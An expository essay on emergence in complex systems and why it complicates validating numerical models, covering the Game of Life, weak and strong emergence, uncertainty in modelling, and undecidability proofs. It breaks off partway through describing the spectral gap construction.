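# Emergence in complex systems and why it makes numerical models harder to validate

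## Emergence, numerical models and validation

A complex system, such as road traffic, an ant colony, a financial market or the climate, consists of many interacting elements whose joint behaviour is not the sum of their separate behaviours. Emergence is the appearance in such a system of qualitatively new collective behaviour that someone studying one element at a time would have no reason to expect. Scientists and engineers study complex systems largely through numerical models, which are sets of equations or rules that a computer runs to produce quantities people can compare with the world. Governments and companies base decisions on these models, so someone has to validate them, that is, judge whether each one represents the world well enough for the decision at hand. In *Algorithm for Model Validation* (2007), Sornette, Davis and colleagues argued that emergence may make validation harder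 by adding to the "unknown unknowns", important effects that the modellers have not thought of.

### The glider

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, one of the simplest systems that show emergence. It is a grid of square cells, each either alive or dead, which all update at the same time in discrete steps. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours are alive. Every other cell stays as it is.

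Five live cells in a particular arrangement make a glider. Here are its first four steps, with live cells marked by a hash:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
. # . .  . . . .  . . . .  . . . .  . . . .
. . # .  # . # .  . . # .  . # . .  . . # .
# # # .  . # # .  # . # .  . . # #  . . . #
. . . .  . # . .  . # # .  . # # .  . # # #
```

Between step 0 and step 1, the top cell and the left-hand cell of the bottom row die because each has only one live neighbour. Two dead cells come alive because each has exactly three live neighbours, and the other three live cells survive. Every later step also removes two live cells and adds two. At step 4 the original shape is back, one row lower and one column to the right, so the glider travels one cell diagonally every four steps as long as nothing gets in its way.

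Only the pattern moves. Each cell is a fixed place on the grid, and the rule contains no term for motion, speed or direction. The cells that form the pattern at step 4 are mostly different from those that formed it at the start. Still, the pattern behaves enough like an object that people who study Life treat it as one. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Weak Emergence* (1997), describes "glider guns", which emit a new glider at regular intervals, and "eaters", which destroy any glider that runs into them.

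### What "cannot be derived" can mean

Writers often define emergence as behaviour that nobody can derive from the behaviour of the individual elements. This definition covers claims of very different strength, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

Emergence in its mildest sense means that nobody can derive the collective behaviour from the elements in isolation. In the Game of Life, a single live cell on an empty grid has no live neighbours and dies at the next step, and a single dead cell stays dead, so experiments on lone cells would never reveal a glider. This limit is not very troubling, since such experiments leave out everything in the rule that concerns neighbours. Anyone who has the whole rule and the starting pattern can work out the glider with pencil and paper. *A topological approach to the problem of emergence in complex systems* (Pascual-García, 2016) quotes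 the biologist Francis Crick, who used "emergent" in this mild sense and held that one can in principle understand the whole from the parts and knowledge of how they interact.

Weak emergence is a stronger claim. The collective behaviour follows from the elements and their interactions, but the only way to find it is to simulate or observe the whole. In Bedau's strict version, a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the small-scale rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation. By this standard, the glider is at best a borderline case, because four steps are enough to see that the shape recurs, and anybody can then state where it will be after 4,000 steps (1,000 cells along the diagonal) without running them. Bedau's example is another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, which throws out debris and gliders in all directions. It settles down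 after 1,103 steps, leaving stable debris in a region of 51 by 109 cells, but as far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to learn whether it would grow for ever was to run it. Bedau insists that the need to simulate has nothing to do with human limitations, since an ideal calculator would get through the 1,103 steps faster but would still have to go through them. Other writers discuss this property as computational irreducibility.

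Weakly emergent behaviour can still be quite regular. Bedau points out that most random starting grids in Life soon produce a glider, and that the proportion can be measured accurately by running many of them. So someone may know a reliable statistical law about runs in general without being able to predict a particular run.

The most radical claim, strong emergence, is that a system's collective behaviour would not follow even from complete knowledge of its elements and their interactions. If a real system behaved this way, no simulation containing only its elements and their known interactions could reproduce the behaviour, however large the computer.

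The distinction dates back at least to 1843, when John Stuart Mill separated cases in which the joint effect of several causes is the sum of their separate effects from cases, typical of chemistry, in which it is not. Mill called the corresponding laws homopathic and heteropathic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains that Mill was concerned with causes and their effects, whereas C. D. Broad, in 1925, asked how the features of a whole relate to the conditions, present at the same time, on which they depend. In a passage that *Emergence's Collapse Problem* quotes, Broad claimed that nobody could deduce the properties of table salt from even the most complete knowledge of sodium or chlorine in isolation, or of their other compounds. Within a few years, quantum mechanics undermined the example by giving physicists a way to calculate chemical bonds. The same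 paper reports a more general objection from the philosopher Jessica Wilson, who holds that failures of deduction are not distinctive of strong emergence, so failing to derive something does not establish that it is strongly emergent.

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the argument a firmer basis in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few fundamental laws, but denied that a scientist could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. His examples come from symmetry. An ammonia molecule, a small pyramid of four atoms, turns itself inside out about thirty billion times a second, as quantum mechanics allows. A heavier molecule of the same shape does so at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule, with about forty atoms, never does, so it keeps its left- or right-handed form. The same laws govern all three molecules, yet the sugar has a lasting handedness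 that ammonia lacks. Anderson also notes that physicists knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, thirty years before anyone explained it. His position is entirely compatible with weak emergence, though it is sometimes read as a defence of strong emergence.

Bedau and Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, gave the labels "weak" and "strong" emergence their current use, though their definitions differ slightly. For Chalmers, a phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level principles, a partly psychological definition that easily includes the glider. They disagree more sharply on strong emergence. Bedau finds it "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, by then some twenty-five years old, as evidence that science has any use for it. Chalmers thinks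 there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. But he argues that a being with unlimited powers of calculation, given all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness, could deduce everything else, including the facts of biology and economics. His defence of strong emergence therefore gives no reason to look for it in traffic, weather or markets as such. Modellers of these systems have to deal with weak emergence, which a simulation can in principle produce if its elements and interactions are right.

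### Numerical models and how people check them

The fullest general account of validation is the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), written by a committee of the US National Academies. It describes how a modeller first writes a mathematical model, often a set of differential equations, and then approximates it so that a computer can solve it, for example by replacing smooth rates of change with differences between neighbouring points on a grid. An agent-based model instead gives each individual (a driver, a trader, a person who may catch influenza) some rules of behaviour, and the collective outcome arises from their interaction.

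Neither sort of model can include everything, so modellers usually resort to coarse-graining, which means describing a system by fewer, larger-scale quantities and dropping the fine detail. For example, an engineer may work with the pressure of a gas and ignore its molecules. Coarse-graining saves computing time but requires new assumptions. The National Research Council gives the example of "artificial viscosity", which lets a fluid simulation represent shock waves without the small-scale friction that shapes real ones. It reproduces flat shock waves in a single material, as its inventors intended, but goes wrong in various ways with several materials or more complex geometry.

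Checking a model involves separate tasks that are easily confused. One is verification, which tests whether the code correctly solves the model's own equations or rules. For a program that plays the Game of Life, a sensible test is to enter a glider and see whether it reappears four steps later, shifted one cell diagonally. Real codes are harder to verify because the exact answer is seldom available. The National Research Council treats bugs as normal in any reasonably complex code and warns that no number of passed tests can prove a code free of errors.

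Validation means comparing a model with observations to judge whether it represents the world well enough for its intended use. Validation does not apply to the Game of Life itself, because it does not represent anything. If a biologist proposed it as a model of a bacterial colony, it would need validation, and it might be useless as a model even if the program had been perfectly verified.

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters to improve its fit to data. It is often necessary because theory does not determine every parameter. But a good fit after calibration is weaker evidence than it looks, since the modeller chose the parameters to get it. A fairer test compares the model with observations that were not used to calibrate it.

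By definition, a model can be valid only for a particular use. *Recommend Research Directions for Improving the Validation of Complex Systems Models* (Vugrin, Trucano and colleagues, 2017), written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, starts from this point and notes that a model that informs a high-consequence decision may have to meet a much tighter tolerance than one that does not. The use also determines the quantity of interest, which is the output on which the decision depends. The National Research Council gives the example of an aluminium rod that hits an aluminium plate at high speed. One user may want to know how deep the rod goes, to within a couple of millimetres, while another may care about the fine structure of the metal afterwards. A simulation that treats both pieces of metal as a fluid may serve the first user well, but it leaves out the strength of the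 material and is of very little use to the second.

Validation can be almost routine when the same kind of prediction is made and checked repeatedly. The National Research Council compares two ways of forecasting the next day's maximum temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. The crude method repeats today's maximum, and 90 per cent of actual temperatures fall within 14°F of it. The National Weather Service uses computational models, and 90 per cent of actual temperatures fall within 6°F of its forecast. Anyone can then decide whether 6°F is accurate enough for their purpose. Most decisions about complex systems have no such record of predictions and outcomes to draw on.

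### Kinds of uncertainty

Modellers distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from variability in the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge and which more knowledge could reduce. The National Research Council illustrates the difference with a stockpile of weapons. Suppose that the factory makes one dud in ten, at random. Alternatively, suppose that every weapon depends on the same untested piece of science, and that experts see a 10 per cent chance that the science is wrong. In both cases any single weapon has a 0.1 probability of failure. But the probability that two given weapons both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, where the weapons either all work or all fail. The owner of the stockpile would most want to know which case applies, and the failure probability of a single weapon doesn't show this.

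Epistemic uncertainty includes both known unknowns, such as a parameter whose value the modellers know they lack, and unknown unknowns, which are effects that matter but have not occurred to them. Errors can also lie in either the value of a parameter or the structure of the model. Modellers call the systematic error that results from a wrong structure model-form error. Vugrin and colleagues define it as the observation minus both the simulated value and the random error. They note that many modellers assume this remainder is zero, and that the assumption is frequently false for complex systems. Their example is a model that treats a war between the US military and Al Qaeda as a war between two states. Decades of data on wars between states would support the model's prediction of a quick American victory, but adjusting its parameters would not correct the error, because Al Qaeda did not operate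 like a state.

One everyday example, which the National Research Council uses throughout its account, can illustrate all of these. Some people want to know how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres, but their tower is only 60 metres high. Their model is free fall without air resistance, which gives a fall time of t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. For the exercise, they know only that g is between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, so the predicted time for 100 metres ranges from about 4.1 to 5.0 seconds. They time drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres, use the results to calibrate g, and keep a drop from 60 metres for validation. The prediction for 60 metres agrees well with the measurement.

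The aleatory part is the scatter in the readings. The ball leaves the hand slightly differently each time, and the person with the stopwatch reacts with a slightly different delay, so the measured times vary, with about 95 per cent falling within 0.2 seconds of the true one. More drops will give a better average but will not reduce the scatter. The value of g is a known unknown, and an error in it is a parameter error, which more drops do help reduce.

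Leaving out air resistance is a model-form error. It hardly matters for a bowling ball at these speeds, but it would for a basketball, and no value of g can correct it, because air resistance grows with speed. Calibration would even make the error harder to notice. The g fitted to a basketball's fall would be too low, which would offset the missing resistance, and the model might fit the short drops tolerably while its error grew with height.

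In a later version, the National Research Council adds air resistance to the model, calibrates it on a bowling ball, a baseball and a basketball, and then considers a softball dropped from 100 metres. Nobody has dropped a ball from that height or dropped a softball at all, so this case is outside the model's tested range, meaning the conditions under which it has been compared with observations. A softball's size and density are within the range of the other three balls, which is somewhat reassuring, but its surface is different, and air resistance depends on the surface. The committee considers it an open research question how much extra uncertainty to allow for this. Serious modelling normally faces the same problem, because a model with many parameters has so many possible combinations of conditions that almost every new case is untested in some respect.

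An error in the stopwatch could be an unknown unknown. The National Research Council mentions that the watch might run slightly fast. If it gains 2 per cent and nobody has thought of this, every recorded time is 2 per cent too long, and since g = 2h/t², calibration gives a g that is about 4 per cent too low. The validation drop from 60 metres still agrees with the prediction, because the people on the tower time it with the same watch and both numbers contain the same error. The prediction for 100 metres is wrong by about a tenth of a second. If somebody had suspected the watch, they could have given its error a plausible range, as they did for g, making it a known unknown. They could have discovered the error with a second watch, but not by comparing the model with these readings.

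## How emergence is said to create unknown unknowns

Sornette and colleagues worried about unknown unknowns that are hard to detect because each part of the system behaves as expected when tested alone, and unexpected behavior appears only when the parts act together. Their first example is the software that engineers use to simulate electronic circuits.

### From circuits to the climate

Circuit designers can take their models of transistors and other components from libraries that come with the simulation software. Allen Hefner, who founded and chaired a working group on model validation for the US standards agency NIST and the engineers' association IEEE, wrote in 2003 that there was "no systematic way to determine the range of applicability" of these library models. Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) quote him in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*, a longer version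 of the same paper. They trace the difficulty to threshold effects, in which a change makes little difference up to some point and a large difference beyond it. They argue that, because of these effects, an engineer cannot validate a circuit model by testing the circuit component by component.

A hypothetical circuit illustrates this claim. Twenty logic gates share one power supply. Each gate that switches draws a burst of current that briefly lowers the supply voltage by 0.05 volts, and a gate misreads its input if the voltage drops by more than 0.6 volts. An engineer who tests the gates one at a time sees a drop of 0.05 volts and no errors. In the assembled circuit, twelve gates can switch together without errors because the drop is exactly 0.6 volts. If thirteen switch together, the voltage drops by 0.65 volts and gates begin to misread their inputs, which makes other gates switch when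 they should not.

Hefner's complaint was about the range of conditions in which a component model holds, and Sornette and colleagues added the explanation by thresholds. The two ideas are compatible, because the other gates in an assembled circuit may make a gate work at a supply voltage at which nobody tested it.

Sornette and colleagues find the same difficulty in models of the global climate and in simulations of a complete aircraft or nuclear weapon. The people who maintain a nuclear arsenal must extrapolate from many component models, which they can test at small scale in a laboratory, to the full explosion of an ageing weapon. In the climate, feedbacks link so many mechanisms that nobody can assess the effect of any one in isolation.

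These cases differ in how easily people can test the whole system. An engineer can build the circuit and measure it, and a manufacturer can fly a prototype. Nobody can observe the climate of 2100 in advance, and a country that has given up nuclear tests cannot explode a weapon to check a code. The circuit is therefore the clearest example of the problem but also the easiest one to fix.

### "Rarely" and "cannot"

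In both versions of their paper, Sornette and colleagues introduce emergence as perhaps the biggest surprise in the theory of complex systems. In the short version, they write that people can "rarely" derive or guess the new collective behaviour from the behaviour of each element, but in the longer version they write "cannot".

Sornette and colleagues do not need a claim as strong as "cannot". If they mean each element in isolation, this is emergence in its mildest sense, and the claim is close to a truism. If they mean the elements together with their interactions, the claim amounts to strong emergence, which no such model could reproduce, and that would fit badly with their own conclusion that validation is possible to some degree. It is also false that people can never guess collective behaviour, since physicists have predicted some striking examples. "Rarely" avoids these difficulties,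 but testing it would require a count of how often people had anticipated a system's collective behaviour from its parts, and Sornette and colleagues argue from examples instead.

Their conclusions differ in the same way. In the longer version, validation requires "an understanding" of emergence. This is too strong, because the forecasters' record in Norman, Oklahoma, is good reason to trust tomorrow's temperature forecast whether or not anyone understands how weather systems form. In the short paper, "full control" of validation requires only an attempt to account for emergence, and emergence only "may contribute" to epistemic uncertainty. One case would be enough to establish that weaker claim, however many models turned out to have no surprises. But the claim is too cautious for a modeller to work out from it how much extra uncertainty to allow for.

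### The practice under attack

Engineers who model nuclear reactors and weapons often arrange their tests in a pyramid, which Vugrin and colleagues call a validation hierarchy. The base has many separate-effects tests, each checking one component of the model. The middle has fewer integral tests, each involving several components or subsystems at once. The top has very few tests of the full system.

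This shape makes sense because small tests are usually cheap, and when one fails, the engineer knows which component model to fix. A failure higher up is harder to interpret. Petty points out in *Modeling and Validation Challenges for Complex Systems* that an error in a combined model's output may come from any of the component models or from the way they exchange data.

Vugrin and colleagues doubt whether the lower tests give meaningful information about systems considered irreducible, meaning that replicating the behaviour of the individual components is not enough to represent the behaviour of the whole accurately. Measuring how one ant forages may be fairly easy, for instance, but the result does not represent how a colony forages. They raise this doubt as a question for research, along with how far one can break up a system and still learn something from the pieces. They are not entirely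 independent of the short 2007 paper, because one of them, Timothy Trucano, reviewed it.

The doubt applies mainly to the base of the pyramid, since the integral tests combine parts and so allow interactions to appear. An engineer who put five of the twenty gates on one supply would measure a drop of 0.25 volts and might well suspect that adding more gates would cause trouble. But a small group does not always show how a large one will behave. Vugrin and colleagues give the example of modelling the spread of disease in Chicago, which has about three million people. A simulation with three agents would be useless, and one with three million may need more computing power than is available. Modellers have no formal guidance on which number in between is enough, because the group's behaviour does not grow in proportion to its size.

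### The argument step by step

Sornette and colleagues do not set out their argument formally, but one can rebuild it from the cautious wording as follows:

1. For many important systems, people can run few or no tests of the whole under the conditions that matter, so their confidence in a model rests mainly on tests of its parts.
2. The parts of a complex system can together produce qualitatively new behaviour, which people can rarely derive or guess from the behaviour of each part.
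3. A model can therefore pass every test of its parts while the modellers remain unaware of some collective behaviour of the real system.
4. Some of this behaviour affects the quantity of interest.
5. Emergence can therefore leave the modellers with unknown unknowns, and they should allow for these when they validate the model.

Secret sharing, a technique from cryptography, proves that individual parts can contain no information about a whole. Ryan (2006) uses it as an example in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*. Several people each hold a piece of data, and they can recover the secret only by combining enough pieces. Suppose the secret is 3, chosen from the whole numbers 0 to 6. Its owner picks a random multiplier, say 5, and calculates 3 + 5 × 1 = 8 and 3 + 5 × 2 = 13. The owner divides each result by 7 and gives one person the first remainder, 1, and another person the second,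 6. The person with the 1 cannot narrow down the secret, because each of the seven possible secrets has exactly one multiplier that would produce a 1. With both numbers, the two people can subtract 1 from 6 to find the multiplier, 5, and 3 is then the only secret that fits.

Ryan generalizes from such cases by distinguishing the scope of a description, which is the set of components and moments in time it covers, from its resolution, which is the finest detail it captures. If two descriptions have the same scope, anyone with the finer one can in principle obtain the coarser one by discarding detail, so the coarser one contains nothing new. A property is new, in Ryan's sense, only if it belongs to a set of components and to no smaller set. So an engineer cannot make up for a missing test of the whole by measuring each part more precisely. But cryptographers design secret sharing so that the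 pieces reveal nothing, whereas testing a single gate does reveal a clue, the drop of 0.05 volts. Secret sharing therefore shows that the third step can hold in an extreme form, but not how often it does.

### Two routes to an unknown unknown

The argument still has a gap, because modellers can run a model that combines the parts, and this may show behaviour that nobody would have guessed. Emergence leaves an unknown unknown only if something else has also gone wrong, which can happen in two ways.

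Sometimes the model can produce the behaviour, but nobody has run it under the right conditions. Suppose that the circuit model includes the drop in supply voltage. At any instant each of the twenty gates either switches or does not, which makes 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. An engineer who tries a few hundred of them, with five or so gates switching each time, may never see an error. The remedy is to run the model more, preferably in a deliberate search for unexpected behaviour. Chérel, Cottineau and Reuillon (2015), in *Beyond Corroboration*, automated such a search with an evolutionary method that looks for patterns unlike the ones it has already found. In a model of collective motion, it found all the kinds of motion that researchers already knew the model could produce, and did much better than three standard ways of choosing the inputs in advance. That is encouraging, but the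 test covered only known behaviour, so it doesn't show how much unknown behaviour a search would miss.

A run shows only what the model does. Petty notes that there may be no observations of the real system with which to compare newly found behaviour. The discovery then turns an unknown unknown into a known unknown, and someone still has to check it by observing the real system. Sornette and colleagues describe a case in which such a check confirmed the prediction. Cuervo, a fluid code from Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated a shock wave hitting two columns of heavy gas in air. It predicted a bridge of material between two spirals of gas that had appeared separate in older experiments, which used fog to make the flow visible. A better imaging technique later revealed the bridge.

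In the other, more troublesome case, the real system behaves in a way that the model cannot show because the modellers left out an interaction on which the behaviour depends. If the circuit model gives every gate a perfectly steady supply, all million combinations will run without an error. Petty calls this the risk of overabstraction, in which the modeller simplifies the system and unintentionally removes the cause of some emergent behaviour. Running the model more times would not expose the mistake, but measuring the real circuit while thirteen or more gates switch together would. Even a test of the full circuit would miss it if the circuit were only lightly loaded. Petty also warns against relying on experts to say whether the model's behaviour looks right, since they may have little direct knowledge of emergent behaviour and may misjudge how likely it is.

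A common test called a "twin experiment" cannot expose a missing interaction. In this test, a modeller generates artificial observations with one simulation and then checks whether a second model can recover them. Sornette and colleagues give the example of a fluid made up of point vortices, which are idealised whirlpools. The modeller who fits a point-vortex model to such data already knows the most important fact about the system, that it consists of point vortices. With a real fluid, the modeller might be wrong about what the system consists of.

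Sornette and colleagues call the search for missing "dimensions" of a model the hardest problem in validation. Comparing the model with observations can show that its structure is wrong, but Vugrin and colleagues point out that the modeller cannot locate the fault from the size of the discrepancy. The search is easier if a more general theory exists. Special relativity, for example, shows that Newton's mechanics holds only for bodies much slower than light. Without such a theory, Sornette and colleagues suggest adding random new dimensions to the model and checking whether its results still hold. In the circuit, an engineer with no particular reason to suspect the supply could vary its voltage at random in the model. If errors appeared, the supply voltage would become a known unknown that someone could measure.

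### Emergence and ignorance come apart

Emergent behaviour is no longer unknown once somebody has discovered it, though it can still be hard to calculate. Everyone who models road traffic, for example, knows about jams. Sornette and colleagues themselves cite phase transitions, such as the freezing of a liquid, as collective behaviour that physicists can place within a more general theory, the statistical physics of very many particles.

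Some unknown unknowns have nothing to do with emergence. The fast stopwatch was one. Another would be a reaction that nobody thought to include in a model of a chemical plant or a nuclear reactor. Even if it only added its own heat to that of the other reactions, the predicted temperature would be wrong. Sornette and colleagues give a similar example, in which a climate modeller forgets that living things vary in time and space and so affect where carbon dioxide is stored. They use it to illustrate plain ignorance, without appealing to emergence.

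Neither implies the other, so the argument has to be that emergence makes unknown unknowns more common or more harmful. Counting gives some support to the claim that they are more common. Twenty components need twenty separate tests, but they form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a modeller could overlook an interaction in any of them. Most of these interactions will be negligible in practice, so the better argument is that emergence makes omissions more harmful. In a system without thresholds or feedback, leaving out a small effect usually causes a small error. In the circuit, an engineer could reasonably dismiss a drop of 0.05 volts as too small to matter, and the model would then miss a complete failure. These are reasons to expect a link, but only comparing models in use could show how strong it is.

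### The older claim that validation is impossible

Long before Sornette and colleagues brought emergence into the debate, people disputed whether models can be validated at all. Rykiel (1996) complained that some authors considered validation essential and others considered it impossible. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made the best-known case for impossibility in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. By "verification" they meant demonstrating that a model is true, which is much more than checking its code. They argued that nobody can do this for models of natural systems, because those systems are open and model results are not unique.

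A system is open if something outside the stated premises can affect the result. Oreskes and colleagues imagine someone who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because there has been a death in the family. The promise was sincere, but it did not cover every circumstance. A groundwater model is incomplete too. Its makers know properties such as the permeability of the rock at only a few places, and they average over the pores through which the water flows. They also usually measure these properties on a much smaller scale than the model's blocks, which may be metres or kilometres across. The argument comes closest to emergence here, because the properties of small samples do not simply add up to those of a large block.

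Different models can produce the same output, and two errors may cancel so that a faulty model appears correct. A good fit therefore does not prove that a model is true. Oreskes and colleagues add that modellers who keep back some data for a final test typically find a poor match and adjust the model again, which makes the test part of the calibration.

The same reasoning applies to simple systems, such as a ball falling from a tower, and Sornette and colleagues base their reply on this generality. Statisticians have taught for decades that a test can reject a hypothesis or fail to reject it, but cannot prove it true. People trust a hypothesis more as it survives more tests. Sornette and colleagues therefore treat validation as a matter of degree and propose a score that rises or falls with each test. They also compare the claim that validation is impossible with proofs that nobody can predict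 certain systems in full detail. In their opinion, such proofs have almost no practical value because scientists generally want only coarse-grained predictions.

If validation means judging whether a model is good enough for a particular use, nobody needs to prove the model true, so the reply does answer the claim that validation is "impossible". But Oreskes and colleagues had already said much the same. They call a successful comparison "confirmation", describe it as a matter of degree, and accept that a model is more likely to be sound if it matches more observations of more varied kinds. Like the groundwater modellers who had rejected the word "validation" before them, they objected largely to the vocabulary. They feared that "validated" would suggest to governments and the public that a model was simply true. In plans for assessing a nuclear waste repository, for instance, they found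 that the first step of validation was to develop a strategy for "demonstrating" that the site complied with the regulations.

The reply also does not solve the problem of non-unique results, which Sornette and colleagues illustrate with two mathematical descriptions of financial returns. A power law and a stretched exponential both fit the available data so well that the best statistical tests cannot distinguish them. They predict different frequencies for losses larger than any on record, and the choice between them affects how many billions of dollars banks should set aside. Trust built up gradually has the same limit when the unknown is emergent. An engineer could run a thousand successful tests with up to twelve gates switching at once and still learn very little about what happens with thirteen.

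### Novelty that no model could reproduce

Ryan goes further and argues that some emergence is beyond every formal model. Ryan calls it "naissance emergence", the first appearance of a property that has never existed anywhere before, so no past observation includes it. A theory that adds up known properties of the components cannot predict it, because the sum is the same however the components are arranged. The theory must instead combine those properties nonlinearly. But there are many nonlinear ways to extend past observations to a new case, and only an experiment can show which is correct. By then the property already exists. Ryan concludes that nobody can predict such a property with certainty, and that mathematical models and computer simulations are "incapable of reproducing" it.

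The second conclusion does not follow from the first. If many theories are compatible with past observations, one of them may be correct, and a simulation based on it would reproduce the new property. The modeller would be unable to prove beforehand that the theory was correct. Oreskes and colleagues describe this problem as non-uniqueness, and it is not specific to emergence, since many theories are also compatible with past observations of a falling ball.

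The Bose–Einstein condensate is a counterexample. Physicists predicted from quantum mechanics that a gas of suitable atoms would collapse into a single quantum state at very low temperature. Decades later, as Sornette and colleagues recount in another context, experimenters produced this state by cooling rubidium to less than a millionth of a degree above absolute zero. An unproved prediction would have been enough to make the condensate a known unknown. Ryan could correctly answer that nobody was certain until the experiment, but people who use models have to act without certainty anyway.

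## Proofs about predicting a whole from its parts

Ryan's argument concerned what nobody can know before an experiment. Mathematicians and physicists have asked the narrower question of whether someone who knows every element and interaction in a system can calculate what the whole will do. For some idealised systems, they have proved that no general method exists. These proofs rest on assumptions, such as infinite size, that no numerical model meets, though writers on complex systems sometimes cite them as limits on prediction in general.

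### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied elementary cellular automata, which are even simpler than the Game of Life. The cells form a single row, and each cell is 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

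Some of these rules have a shortcut. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. A random starting row produces patterns that continue to look random, but a cell's state after 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps can be predicted without running them, by applying the same rule once to the two starting cells 1,048,576 places to its left and right.

Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut, so that finding its state after a million steps takes as much work as running all million steps. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) defines this more precisely: for almost all starting states, any algorithm that predicts the state after t steps needs time at least proportional to t. A program that runs twice as fast is therefore not a shortcut. The paper proves that nobody can predict such a system much faster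 than by simulating it, but this follows directly from the definition. To apply this result to a particular system, somebody would still have to show that the system meets the definition.

Such proofs are scarce for elementary automata. Wolfram hypothesised from numerical experiments that most automata with complicated behaviour are irreducible. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, rule 110 was the only elementary rule for which this had been proved. Rule 110 is universal, which means that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (2026) obtains universality by applying simple rules in turn, so a complicated rule is not required.

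In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that Wolfram's definition is loose. They use a weaker one, under which a system is irreducible if no finite computation can predict its behaviour in the limit of infinite time. Any universal system is irreducible in this sense. But this is a worst-case result, so a typical starting row of rule 110 may still have a shortcut for the first million steps.

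*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) asserts that, because rule 110 is universal, computing a cell's later state requires simulating every step in sequence. It also cites proofs that predicting many automata is "P-complete", which puts the task among the hardest that an ordinary computer can do in reasonable time. These proofs rule out only a large speed-up from sharing the work among many processors, and they assume that some reasonably quick computations resist such a speed-up (P ≠ NC).

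No theorem proves that most complex systems are irreducible. *Prediction* (2010) comes close to claiming otherwise when it states that there is a proof for the data from "most dynamical systems", where "most" refers to a system picked at random from all possible ones. The underlying theorem, from algorithmic information theory, is about the length of descriptions, not the time a computation takes. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits and far fewer short programs, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself. A typical string therefore has no short description. But a million steps of rule 110 from a simple starting row can be described briefly by giving the rule, the row and the number of steps, however long the calculation takes. Traffic, weather and markets are not random picks from all possible systems, so the theorem does not cover them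 and their irreducibility is a conjecture.

### A computer inside a magnet

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly, however long it runs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, is undecidable. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) describes how physicists usually transfer such results to a model of a material. They design the model to contain a general-purpose computer and make some property of the material depend on what the computer does. An algorithm that could always calculate the property would then solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

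*More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) uses the Ising lattice, a standard model of a magnet, to strengthen Anderson's claim that nobody can reconstruct the world from its fundamental laws. The lattice is a square grid of spins, each either 0 or 1. Each spin interacts only with its four nearest neighbours, and an external magnetic field can favour either value at any site. Every arrangement of the spins has an energy, and Gu and colleagues consider the arrangement with the lowest energy.

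With suitable interactions, the lowest-energy arrangement of spins can perform logic. Suppose two neighbouring spins, a and b, each 0 or 1, contribute an energy of a + b − 2ab. This is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, so b is a copy of a at the lowest energy. Larger blocks of spins can split signals, let them cross, or represent the operation NAND, from which engineers can build any digital circuit.

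Gu and colleagues join such blocks into a repeating pattern in which each row of blocks calculates the next step of a cellular automaton from the row above. A magnetic field along the top edge fixes the spins there, which sets the automaton's starting row. If the automaton is universal, the lowest-energy arrangement of spins contains the full record of the computation that the starting row specifies.

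They still have to connect this record to something a physicist could measure on a large scale. They use the automaton's "prosperity", the proportion of live cells averaged over all time, which can depend on the result of the computation. Then they replace the blocks that copy signals with "magnifier" blocks, which copy the signal and also fill up with 1s if it is 1 and 0s if it is 0. If the magnifiers are large enough, they account for nearly all of the lattice's magnetisation, the proportion of spins that are 1. Anyone who could calculate the magnetisation could therefore tell whether the prosperity was below one half, and no algorithm can do that in every case. Other magnifiers give the same result for the correlation between spins a fixed distance apart and for the number of arrangements that share the lowest energy.

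Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that even a "theory of everything" would leave some large-scale behaviour unexplained. The interactions and the field completely fix the magnetisation, so this is not strong emergence, but there is no general method for working the magnetisation out. They acknowledge that physicists can solve many repeating Ising lattices in practice. Their proof covers only the lowest-energy state of a lattice with one edge held fixed, though they expect it to extend to higher temperatures.

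### The spectral gap

A second proof concerns a property that physicists care about a great deal. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a quantum system's lowest state and the next one up, and it determines much of how a material behaves at low temperature. A system is gapped if, as it grows without limit, it keeps a single lowest state and a gap larger than some fixed amount. It is gapless if the energies above the lowest state merge into a continuum. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can tell in general which of the two a system is, even for square lattices with the same interactions between neighbours everywhere. Their construction has four steps:

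1. They choose interactions whose lowest-energy state is a superposition of all the steps of a computation, an idea that goes back to Richard Feynman. They write the program's input, a whole number, into the interactions themselves.
2. They add some energy if the computation halts. A single copy of the computer is not enough, because this extra energy shrinks to nothing as the lattice grows.
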